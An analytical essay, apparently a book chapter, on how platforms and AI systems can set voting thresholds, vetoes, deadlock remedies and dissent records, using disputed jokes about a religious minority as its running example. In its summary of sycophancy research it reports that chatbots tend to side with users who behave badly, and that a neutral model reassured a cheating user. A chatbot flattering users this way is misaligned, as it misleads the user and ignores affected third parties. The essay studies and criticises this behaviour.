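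As the required share of votes rises, external costs fall because fewer people can be overruled, but decision-making costs rise because more people have to agree. The best threshold minimizes the total of the two. For example, suppose the external cost is 100(1 − q)² and the decision-making cost is 25q⁴, where q is the required share. These formulas are invented, but they have the right general shape.

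| Share that must agree | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 24.0 | 1.7 | 25.7 |
| 67% | 10.9 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| 77% | 5.3 | 8.8 | 14.1 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 16.4 | 17.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The total is lowest at a threshold of about 77%. If being overruled were twice as harmful, the best threshold would rise to about 85%, and if reaching agreement took twice as much effort, it would fall to about 68%. A platform could therefore reasonably require more support for banning a user permanently than for hiding a comment during a breaking news story.

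The best threshold doesn't have to lie between majority and unanimity. If reaching agreement took almost no time or effort, unanimity would be best. The chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision-making costs matter.

Systematic disagreement causes a more serious problem for this method. The calculation suits a person who expects to win some votes and lose others, but the 30 expect to lose every vote about these jokes. The 70 can always overrule them at any threshold up to 70%, but never at 71%. The 70 will prefer the lower threshold and the 30 the higher one, so choosing a threshold repeats the original dispute. It would be easier for people to agree on one threshold for many types of dispute before they know which side of each they will be on.

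A high threshold favours the default, as described earlier. It can also hide dissent, because people who could block a decision may give in to avoid being blamed for the delay, and the vote then records agreement that doesn't exist.

### Calling a majority a majority

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, starts from unanimity as a moral principle. Nobody should be bound by a commitment they did not authorise, and people with more at stake should have more standing. In the paper's formula, a decision has authorisation if

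stakes of those who consent ≥ θ × stakes of everyone affected

where θ is the threshold. Suppose each of the 70 has a stake of 1 and each of the 30, who have to live with the jokes, has a stake of 3. The total is 160, of which the 30 hold 90, or 56%. With θ at 0.5, they could authorise removal on their own. With θ at 1, the weights no longer matter, because anyone with any stake at all can block the decision.

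Only unanimity (θ = 1) satisfies the axiom, so one objection is that holdouts, strategic vetoes and emergencies would paralyse any group that followed it. Farzulla calls this objection serious and accepts that institutions may use a lower threshold when unanimity is impractical or impossible. But they should describe the lower threshold as a relaxation of the principle and admit that it binds some people without their authorisation. In an emergency, they should also record why they lowered the threshold, when the exception ends and what approval or remedy will follow.

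This reply prevents a platform from presenting a majority vote as everyone's consent, but it doesn't help the platform choose a threshold. Farzulla argues that doing nothing still selects the default, so whoever designed the default is part of the decision procedure. By that reasoning, leaving the jokes online binds the 30 without their authorisation, just as removing them would bind the 70. If both sides hold firm, every available outcome violates the axiom.

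Weighting votes by stakes also gives people a reason to exaggerate their stakes. Farzulla suggests using measures of exposure that outsiders can audit, and perhaps capping the weights. Farzulla also proposes a formula that predicts friction from people's stakes, how well their goals align and how much information is missing. In the simulations Farzulla reports, treating these factors separately predicted the outcome better than the formula did. A platform that wants to know how disagreement affects its decisions would do better to measure its own delays.

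### A system in which every proposal failed

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested what happens when AI evaluators with different priorities each have a veto. The six evaluators ran on two language models, and each evaluator had its own concern, such as security proofs, simplicity or cost. They judged six designs for a system that lets computers agree even when some fail or send false information. All six designs already met the experiment's basic requirements.

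When acceptance had to be unanimous, the evaluators accepted none of the six designs. Evaluators focused on proofs objected to the efficient designs, and those focused on efficiency objected to the designs with the clearest proofs. When the researchers averaged the evaluators' scores and accepted any design above 0.6 out of 1, all six passed. Averaging removed the deadlock, but it also meant that no single objection could affect the result.

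The researchers then had the evaluators design a compromise rule. A proposal passed if it met four conditions:

- No other proposal scored at least as well with every evaluator and better with one of them.
- No evaluator scored it too far below that evaluator's favourite.
- Enough evaluators supported it, with the requirement relaxing from one round to the next.
- Every evaluator with a concrete technical objection had withdrawn it or accepted the response.

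This rule accepted two designs. Five of the six evaluators then approved changes to its settings, and the revised rule accepted three.

The experiment ran each rule only once, so the improvement from two to three rests on a single extra design. Acceptance also doesn't show that a decision was good. Without a separate measure of quality, nobody can tell whether the compromise rule rejected bad designs or just unpopular ones.

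The compromise rule would also work less well for the disputed jokes. It ignores objections that don't identify a checkable defect, so it would discard the view of the 18 people who think a platform should not publish such jokes anywhere. The round limit guarantees a decision, but an evaluator with a valid technical objection can hold out until the rounds run out, and the rule then rejects the proposal and keeps the status quo.

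### A system that learned from vetoes

Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, used vetoes during training instead. Chatbots tend to take the user's side in personal conflicts, even when the user is behaving badly. The researchers' method, called PlurPO, trains a model to consider the other people involved:

1. The model reads a user's account of a conflict and identifies three other people whom it affects.
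2. It writes ten possible answers, some from those people's perspectives.
3. A frozen copy of the model plays the three people and the user, and each of them accepts or vetoes every answer.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer answers that all four accepted over answers that at least one vetoed.

In a sample of 500 answers from the first round of training, at least one simulated person vetoed about 84% of the answers that criticised the user and 85% of those that supported the user. By the third round, these rates had fallen to 68% and 75%.

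Training could continue because it needed only one accepted and one vetoed answer to the same prompt. With a veto rate of 84%, at least one of ten answers would be accepted about 83% of the time if the vetoes were independent. The real figure is probably lower, because the simulated people judged whether an answer supported or criticised the user, and several of the ten would take the same stance. But a prompt with no accepted answer only reduces the training data. Once trained, the model answers every user without a vote.

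Before training, the main model tested, Qwen3-8B, endorsed the user's action 83% of the time when it took a clear position on general advice questions. After training, it did so 49% of the time, compared with about 50% for human respondents. When the researchers replaced the vetoes with the model's own choice between pairs of answers, its endorsement rate rose to 89%, so the vetoes seem to have mattered. However, training also made the model more likely to blame users whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the right.

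With another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure did cause paralysis because the simulated people vetoed every answer, which left nothing to learn from. The researchers had an AI coding tool adjust the prompts and settings until training worked. They could do this because no real person had cast a veto. On the platform, the equivalent would be replacing stakeholders until they agreed.

Vetoes can therefore guide a system without stopping it if the system has several options and uses vetoes only to rank them. They don't help with a single yes/no question. The simulated vetoes may also not match those of the people concerned, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations may reflect stereotypes.

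### Ways to end a deadlock

When a veto or a high threshold applies to a real ruling, the platform needs to decide in advance what will happen if agreement fails.

| Remedy | Trigger | Result | Cost to the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited veto | A proposal affects a right named in advance | The proposal fails | Others can outvote it on everything else |
| Falling threshold | A set period passes without agreement | A smaller majority can decide | Its power to block expires |
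| Deadline with a chosen default | Time runs out | The default takes effect | It loses if the default favours the other side |
| Provisional decision | Waiting would do harm and the ruling is reversible | A temporary ruling applies until a fixed date | It bears any harm in the meantime |
| Referral | The vote is too close under the rules | A designated person decides | The outcome depends on who that person is |

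**Limited vetoes.** The platform might give the religious minority a veto over any rule that would let people publish its members' home addresses, but not over rules about jokes. Farzulla makes the related point that people should not be able to trade away certain rights, so the platform should exclude options that violate them before anyone votes. Otherwise, many small benefits to the majority could outweigh a serious harm to a few people. Someone still has to decide whether a case involves a protected right, or each side will describe every dispute as a rights violation.

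A platform can also limit how many options a group may block. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) develops a rule that makes this limit proportional to the group's size. A group that makes up 30% of voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and prefer more than 70% of the options on the list to it. For a group that makes up 70% of voters, the threshold falls to 30% of the options.

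Suppose the list has four options: keep the jokes openly, show them behind a warning, remove them from some forums, or remove them everywhere. The 70 rank them in that order and disapprove of both kinds of removal, while the 30 rank them in reverse and disapprove of keeping the jokes openly. The 30 prefer three of the four options (75%) to "keep openly", so they can block it. The 70 can block both kinds of removal, which leaves only the warning.

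Dong and colleagues cite a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that proportional blocking power is the most a rule can give without sometimes leaving no options. But the protection depends on which options are listed. If the list contained only "keep", "warn" and "remove", the 30 would prefer 67% of the options to "keep" and could not block it. If the 70 added a second wording of "keep" to the original four options, the 30 would prefer 60% of the list to either wording and could block neither. The rule may also leave several options, and the platform would still have to choose one.

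The platform could use a **falling threshold**, requiring 80% support in the first week, 75% in the second and 70% from the third. This always produces a ruling in the example, but the 70 know they can win by waiting two weeks.

Whether the 70 compromise sooner depends on the default and on how long the ruling will matter. Suppose the jokes stay hidden until there is a ruling, and the 70 value each week of open display at 1, each week behind a warning at 0.7 and each week hidden at 0. If people will discuss the event behind the dispute for four weeks, agreeing to the warning now is worth 2.8 to the 70, while waiting two weeks for open display is worth 2. If the rule will last a year, the warning is worth 36.4 and waiting is worth 50. The falling threshold therefore gives the 30 bargaining power over short-lived decisions but very little over permanent ones. If the jokes stay up during negotiations,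 the 70 lose nothing by waiting, however short the dispute is.

If stakeholders choose a default before a dispute begins, letting it take effect at a deadline counts as a decision. The platform would still need to make the choice explicit. Farzulla warns against treating silence as consent, and notes that a formal veto gives people little influence if an automated system acts before they can use it.

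If the default is to keep the jokes or to remove them, the side that prefers that outcome can get it by stalling. With the warning as the default, neither side can get its favourite outcome by refusing to negotiate, and neither ends up with its worst. But if changing the default takes 80% support, the warning will probably be permanent. The 70 who want to keep the jokes could also vote for "keep" as the default if the platform asks about these jokes specifically, so the platform should settle defaults for many types of content together.

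Provisional decisions are most useful when people disagree partly because they lack information. The platform might put the jokes behind a warning for 90 days, measure how often members of the minority still encounter them, and agree beforehand what result would lead to removal. If the dispute is only about values, the trial will produce no relevant evidence, and both sides will vote the same way again. The temporary ruling should expire automatically, because otherwise whoever benefits from it will have a reason to delay the review.

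This remedy does not suit irreversible decisions, such as who receives a donated kidney. For reversible decisions, stakeholders can later authorise a rule's continued use, but Farzulla argues that this does not make its original imposition authorised.

**Referral to people.** *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) sets out a voting rule for approving changes in AI systems. A change fails if a designated veto holder rejects it or if total rejections reach a set number. Otherwise, it passes if it has enough approvals. The system escalates any remaining changes to people.

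The gap between the approval and rejection thresholds determines how much work this creates. Suppose the platform asks ten randomly chosen stakeholders about each comment. It keeps the comment if at least eight want to keep it, removes it if at least four want to remove it, and refers every 7–3 vote to a moderator. If everybody would keep the comment but each person makes a mistake 5% of the time, about 1% of cases go to a moderator. If 70% of stakeholders firmly want to keep it and 30% firmly want to remove it, about 27% of cases do.

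Asking more people increases the number of referrals. With 100 stakeholders per comment and the same percentage thresholds, the vote will nearly always be close to 70/30, so about 96% of cases go to a moderator. If the platform handles 1,000 such comments a day and each referral takes five minutes, increasing the panel size from ten to 100 raises the moderators' workload from about 22 hours a day to about 80.

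These rates come from invented thresholds, but a shortage of people willing to give verdicts may also partly explain why Wikipedia's requests for comment go stale. A referral system needs a deadline and enough staff, or it only moves the backlog from voters to reviewers.

Referral can resolve noise, because a moderator can correct a slip or look up missing context, but she has no neutral answer to a lasting disagreement about values. If the platform picks reviewers at random, referral works like the random-voter rule, and identical jokes receive different rulings. If one reviewer handles them all, the rulings will be consistent but will reflect only her view. It makes more sense to refer each type of comment once, to a panel that includes the affected group, and then apply its ruling to later cases. That would replace hundreds of referrals a day with a few longer decisions.

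### When people can have different outcomes

Some disputes don't need a common ruling. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, applies their cost comparison to the prior question of whether one is needed. A person should compare the costs others would impose on her if everyone acted separately with the costs she would bear if the group decided together. If people's separate choices barely affect each other, a collective vote creates winners and losers needlessly.

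A chatbot that answers questions about a controversy can often avoid choosing a side. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe several ways to do this, using the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under Overton pluralism, the answer covers the range of views people hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. (The Overton window is the range of opinions the public considers acceptable.) Steerable pluralism uses the steerable models described earlier. For example, a user might ask for an answer that prioritizes people with limited mobility.

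An Overton answer keeps the minority view visible to the user. But like a slate of equally long statements, it can make a lopsided split look even unless it includes how common each view is. Someone also has to decide which views to include. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and none tested whether the answers covered the views found within a particular country or subgroup. So there is little evidence about whether a chatbot that covers the main national positions also captures disagreements within, for example, a religious minority.

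Covering several views is also different from taking no position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a comparison model to be neutral, and 96% of its responses to people who described harmful plans neither endorsed nor criticised those plans. But it accepted users' framing and validated their feelings far more often than the PlurPO model did. When one user admitted cheating on his girlfriend, the neutral model reassured him without addressing what he had done. Presenting his girlfriend's point of view might have avoided this.

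Steerable models let people who disagree each receive an answer they find useful. But the user should choose the perspective, because a system that infers it from their religion or race would repeat the mistake of treating group averages as individual views. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may respond to a demographic label with stereotypes. Checking its average accuracy is not enough to catch this. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures gets both groups badly wrong but still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall prefer A.

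Community-specific rules are a compromise between a personal setting and one rule for everyone. Suppose the 100 stakeholders use two forums. In the first, 60 people want to keep the jokes and 5 want to remove them. In the second, 10 want to keep them and 25 want to remove them. If each forum decides by majority, the first keeps the jokes and the second removes them. These separate votes overrule 15 people, whereas a single platform-wide vote would overrule 30. If both forums had the same 70/30 mix, separate votes would also overrule 30. Separate rules also create new minorities, since the 10 people in the second forum who want to keep the jokes lose a vote they would have won on the platform as a whole.

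### When separate outcomes fail

**Shared resources.** A chatbot can describe three policies for a street, but the city can't close the street to cars and leave it open at the same hour. Two patients can't receive the same donated kidney either. Money is easier to divide, although some projects are useless with half their budget.

Dividing a resource can sometimes reduce the conflict. In Farzulla's exploratory simulations, the similarity of agents' goals affected their performance more when they shared more of the environment. But Farzulla warns that dividing resources can also duplicate them, ignore harm to outsiders and lose the benefits of pooling. For example, a small community with its own moderation team might not be able to afford a night moderator.

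A personal filter that lets each user hide the disputed jokes could satisfy the 12 objectors who mainly dislike meeting them in the minority's own forums, but not the 18 who want them gone everywhere. Other people could still read the jokes and act on them, so for these 18, leaving the choice to each user decides the dispute against them and gives the 70 exactly what they wanted.

Personal advice causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In the study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, one question came from a researcher who wanted an AI to write his reviews of conference papers. A model steered entirely by the user might reassure him that he needs to look after himself, at the expense of the authors whose work he had agreed to read. Those authors are also stakeholders, even though they are not in the conversation.

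If users can choose their own safety limits, the weakest setting anyone can select becomes the effective limit for everybody. For example, if each user can decide whether a model will help plan a violent attack, 99 people who choose the strict setting get no protection from the one who doesn't. Letting communities set the limits creates the same problem, because a user refused by one community can go to another.

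A platform can still allow some variation around a common limit. It could ban threats everywhere and let individual forums ban the disputed jokes as well. Stakeholders would then need a shared decision only on the common limit. The 18 who consider the jokes themselves harmful would still lose that decision.

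## Recording dissent and winning the losers' acceptance

The 18 people who think no platform should publish the disputed jokes have lost, and neither more discussion nor a personal filter will give them what they want. But the platform can enforce the ruling today and still store their objections so that a later panel can find them and change the rule.

### What to put in a dissent record

For the disputed jokes, a record might look like this (the figures are invented):

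| Entry | Example | What a later panel can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who disagreed | 30 of 100 stakeholders, 21 of them from the targeted minority | Check whether the same people keep losing |
| How strongly | 26 of the 30 gave the same answer a month later | Set aside slips |
| Reasons | 12 object to meeting the jokes in their own forums, 18 to publication anywhere | See which change would satisfy whom |
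| Cost of the ruling | Members of the minority posted 15% less in the next three months | Weigh harm that nobody could measure beforehand |
| Conditions for reopening | Their posting falls by 25%, or more than 35 people in a new sample of 100 object | Know when to look again |

The platform can only fill in the cost after the ruling, so somebody has to update the record. The platform should also record how it chose the 100 people and whether they could answer each other's arguments. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend documenting such decisions together, because a poor choice at one stage can undo a good one at another. A count of 30 dissenters means little if the platform recruited hardly anyone from the group the jokes target.

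As with provisional rulings, new evidence can help only people whose objections depend on evidence. The 12 may be among them, but the 18 need another way to reopen the decision, such as a fixed review date or a new vote when more people share their view.

A trigger based on new votes has to allow for chance. Suppose the platform polls a fresh sample of 100 people every month and reopens the case if more than 35% object. If the true share of objectors stays at 30%, each poll has about a 12% chance of setting off the trigger, so the platform has a 77% chance of reopening the case at least once in a year when nobody has changed their mind. With samples of 1,000, the yearly chance is below 1%.

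Recording who disagreed can also expose people. A list of people who objected to jokes about a religious minority will include members of that minority, so the platform should store names separately from the objections and publish only counts, leaving out groups so small that their members could be identified.

### How often a court's dissents prevail

Courts already combine an immediate ruling with a lasting record of disagreement. When the US Supreme Court divides, the majority decides the case, and justices who disagree can publish opinions explaining why. These dissents have no legal force, but later justices can adopt their reasoning. In 1983, for example, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented from an abortion ruling and proposed a less strict test for restrictions, based on whether they placed an "undue burden" on women. The Court adopted the test in 1992. The issue reopened again in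 2022, when a new majority overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion.

Most dissents have no such success. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* on Hinkle and Nelson's *How to Lose Cases and Influence People* (2017), the study began with 5,795 dissents written between 1937 and 2014 and found 923 (16%) that a later majority opinion had cited without criticism. Formal reversals are much rarer. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (2026) counts 236 rulings out of 29,202 (0.8%) that overturned an earlier one. The 2005 to 2024 terms had 21, or about one a year.

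Neither figure is the share of dissents that eventually prevail. A majority can cite a dissent on a minor point without adopting its conclusion, and it can overturn a ruling for reasons that no dissenter gave. The Court also hears fewer than 100 of the thousands of cases people bring to it each term, so many dissents never get a second hearing.

How a justice writes a dissent seems to affect whether later courts use it. Hinkle and Nelson found that dissents with more negative emotional language and more distinctive words received more citations. O'Connor's 1983 dissent had 55 negative emotional words and 126 distinctive ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, found that later courts were more likely to cite and discuss dissents that were clearly written and well grounded in legal authorities. In her model,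 a good dissent saves a later court work by supplying a developed argument that the court would otherwise have to write itself. These are correlations, and justices may write with more care and anger about issues that were always likely to come before the courts again.

In this model, lawyers search for old dissents because they want to win new cases. Nobody on a platform has that job, so a platform that copies the model should have its software retrieve earlier dissents whenever a panel reviews a related rule. Fixed entries like those in the table would also help people whose objections are sound but forgettable.

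Some people think published dissent weakens an institution. The law professor Suzanna Sherry has proposed abolishing separate opinions, partly to reduce the celebrity of individual justices, according to SCOTUSblog. Smelcer argues that before the New Deal of the 1930s, justices tended to hold back their dissents when public support for the Supreme Court was low or other branches of government could attack it. The operators of a new and distrusted AI system might publish only the ruling for the same reasons.

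### Whether losers trust a process that shows disagreement

An experiment by researchers at MIT and Oxford suggests that this calculation could be wrong. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied what political scientists call losers' consent, which is when people who opposed a decision still accept it as legitimate. They recruited 181 US crowdworkers to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and priority for domestic job applicants.

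The researchers varied two features of the process. Some participants first spent 45 minutes describing their lives and views to an AI interviewer that spoke aloud. After voting, some saw a visualisation of other people's positions. The four groups, each of 42 to 48 people, had the interview, the visualisation, both or neither. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

The visualisation was a map with one avatar for each interviewee. A language model had used the interviews to predict how far each person would support the proposal. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear recordings of those people describing relevant experiences. On average they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes.

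| Outcome | Effect of the visualisation (standard deviations) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the topic, by their own account | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

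The researchers treated understanding, trust, willingness to comply and feeling heard as the components of legitimacy. An effect of 0.71 is large, and would move a typical participant above about three-quarters of the people who saw no visualisation. The effects on compliance and feeling heard were smaller and just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Participants also judged others as more rational and more worthy of respect. They did not change their minds about the policies, so the extra trust did not come from persuading the losers that they had been wrong.

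Participants did not consistently become more curious about the others or more willing to engage with them. In follow-up interviews, some wanted to continue the conversation, but one doubted that talking with someone of opposing views would end well for either side.

The effects in the table apply to people who had not taken the AI interview. For those who had, the estimated effect on trust falls by 0.53, to 0.18, and the effect on learning falls by 0.72, to 0.21. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If they are right, the result is discouraging for the platform, because the 30 are far more invested in their dispute than a crowdworker is after a 45-minute AI interview.

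The comparison also favoured the visualisation, because people who did not see it received almost no information about why they had lost. One of them described the process as "rigged". The experiment cannot separate the effect of the recordings from that of the vote distribution or the life stories. The decisions were also not binding, so participants could express "willingness to comply" without having to give anything up.

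The model's predictions were another weakness, because they put only 82% of people on the correct side of a proposal. If a model misplaced 18% of each side when mapping the platform's 100 stakeholders, it would show about 37 objectors instead of 30, and about a third of the 37 would actually want to keep the jokes. Fulay and colleagues let participants correct their own position on the map, but a dissent record should go further and use people's actual votes.

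### The argument that an AI system cannot leave conflict open

In her *Noema* essay *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers makes a more basic objection to using AI in such decisions. She starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If so, better listening cannot produce an answer that suits everyone. Democracy copes by letting losers keep their standing, so that opposition parties, courts and second chambers can challenge a decision and a later majority can reverse it.

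Wichers argues that an AI system must optimise for something, such as agreement or user satisfaction. Its designers therefore favour some values over others before anyone has argued about them, and the people who lose cannot vote the designers out. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because people who can read a rule may still have no power to change it. She concludes that the problem is categorical, so a better objective or more careful training would not remove it.

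Her main example is the Habermas Machine. Like the earlier critics, she objects that it aims for agreement, but its group statements were not binding on anyone.

The categorical claim also goes too far. Every decision procedure favours some values in advance, including majority voting, which favours the 70. Democracy protects losers by letting them challenge both the decision and the procedure, and people can build the same protection around an AI system. Wichers accepts something close to this when she praises Team Mirai, a new Japanese party whose chatbot answered voters' questions and collected more than 6,000 suggestions. The party still had to decide which concerns to champion, and voters could respond at the election, where it won 11 seats.

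Even there, losers might have struggled to know where to complain. The chatbot's published code contained a list of blocked terms, and the chatbot ran on a model whose limits another company, Anthropic, had set. A voter who wanted it to discuss a blocked subject might have had to persuade both the chatbot's developers and Anthropic.

### What an appeal can change

Appeals address Wichers's concern only if people can use them to challenge the rule itself. Suppose users appeal 200 decisions to leave posts up. In 40, the classifier misclassified a threat as a joke. In the other 160, it correctly kept a joke that the rule allows but the user wants removed. A careful reviewer reverses the 40 and upholds the 160. The platform can then report that one in five appeals succeeds, even though every appeal against the rule itself failed.

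Individual appeals thus correct noise but don't address systematic disagreement. For that, the platform needs a separate way to challenge the rule, the choice of stakeholders and the objective the model optimises. The simplest is a scheduled review. Once a year, say, a panel could read the dissent record, assess the ruling's downsides and vote again, whether or not anyone has appealed. The temporary rulings discussed earlier expire in a similar way, but permanent rules need a review date too.

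The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to accept complaints about moderation decisions, including decisions to leave reported content up, for at least six months after each decision. Platforms may not decide these complaints using automation alone. But users can complain only that a platform misapplied the law or its own terms, and the Act gives them no vote on those terms.

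Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews a small selection of the company's moderation decisions, is closer to the court model. Its published rulings often set out a minority's reasons without naming the members who hold them. Meta has to follow the Board's ruling on an individual post, but it can reject its policy recommendations.

### When being heard replaces having influence

The MIT and Oxford experiment also shows how a platform could misuse these methods. Among people who did not see the visualisation, those who took the AI interview felt more heard by 0.51 standard deviations, although the researchers had arranged for everyone to lose regardless of what they said. The recordings on the map were genuine, but the researchers chose which profiles to display so that most people appeared to disagree with each participant. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and opponents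 saw mostly supporters. Some participants suspected that the percentages were not real, and one decided to trust them after hearing her own recording on the map.

The staging was reasonable in an experiment about losing. On a real platform, managers could use the same combination to raise trust without conceding anything. They could interview the 30 sympathetically, publish their reasons in full and never change the rule, and satisfaction scores would still improve.

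Hearing people has some value even when they lose. The 30 have no right to win every dispute, and someone who loses a fair vote may still want others to know why she objected. It is deceptive, though, to let people believe their testimony might change a ruling when it cannot. A platform can avoid this by telling participants beforehand what their input could change, but outsiders also need figures that do not depend on how anyone feels.

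| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate, separately for errors and for challenges to rules | Reviewers correct errors but never change a rule | A careless first decision produces many easy reversals |
| Rule changes traceable to a recorded dissent | Reviews take place on time and change nothing | Staff can credit a dissent for a change they had already planned |
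| Repeat losses by group | One group loses nearly every dispute | A group can win many trivial cases |
| Result without the group's input | The ruling is always the same | A group may shape the options before the vote |

The platform needs a long series of disputes to judge repeat losses, because a group can lose several in a row by chance. Even under the random-voter rule, a 30% minority has about a 3% chance of losing ten disputes in a row, but its chance of losing 20 in a row is below 0.1%. The platform should count losses for groups that vote alike as well as for religious or ethnic groups, since the 18 may not share any identity.

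For the last measure, the platform reruns its aggregation rule with one group's votes or comparisons removed. In the earlier example with three options, removing the 30 changes nothing under majority voting, because the jokes stay up either way. Under the max-min rule, removing them changes the ruling from a warning to open display, so the 30 had influence there. This test is impractical with a human jury but easy when software combines the votes.

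There is little direct evidence that dissent records or scheduled reviews give losers influence over AI systems. The court figures come from an institution with nine members who serve for life and lawyers who search its archive. Fulay and colleagues fixed every outcome in their study and suggest that later studies randomise who wins. A better test for the platform would also randomise whether a recorded dissent can change the rule at the next review, and ask the losers a year later whether they still accept the process.
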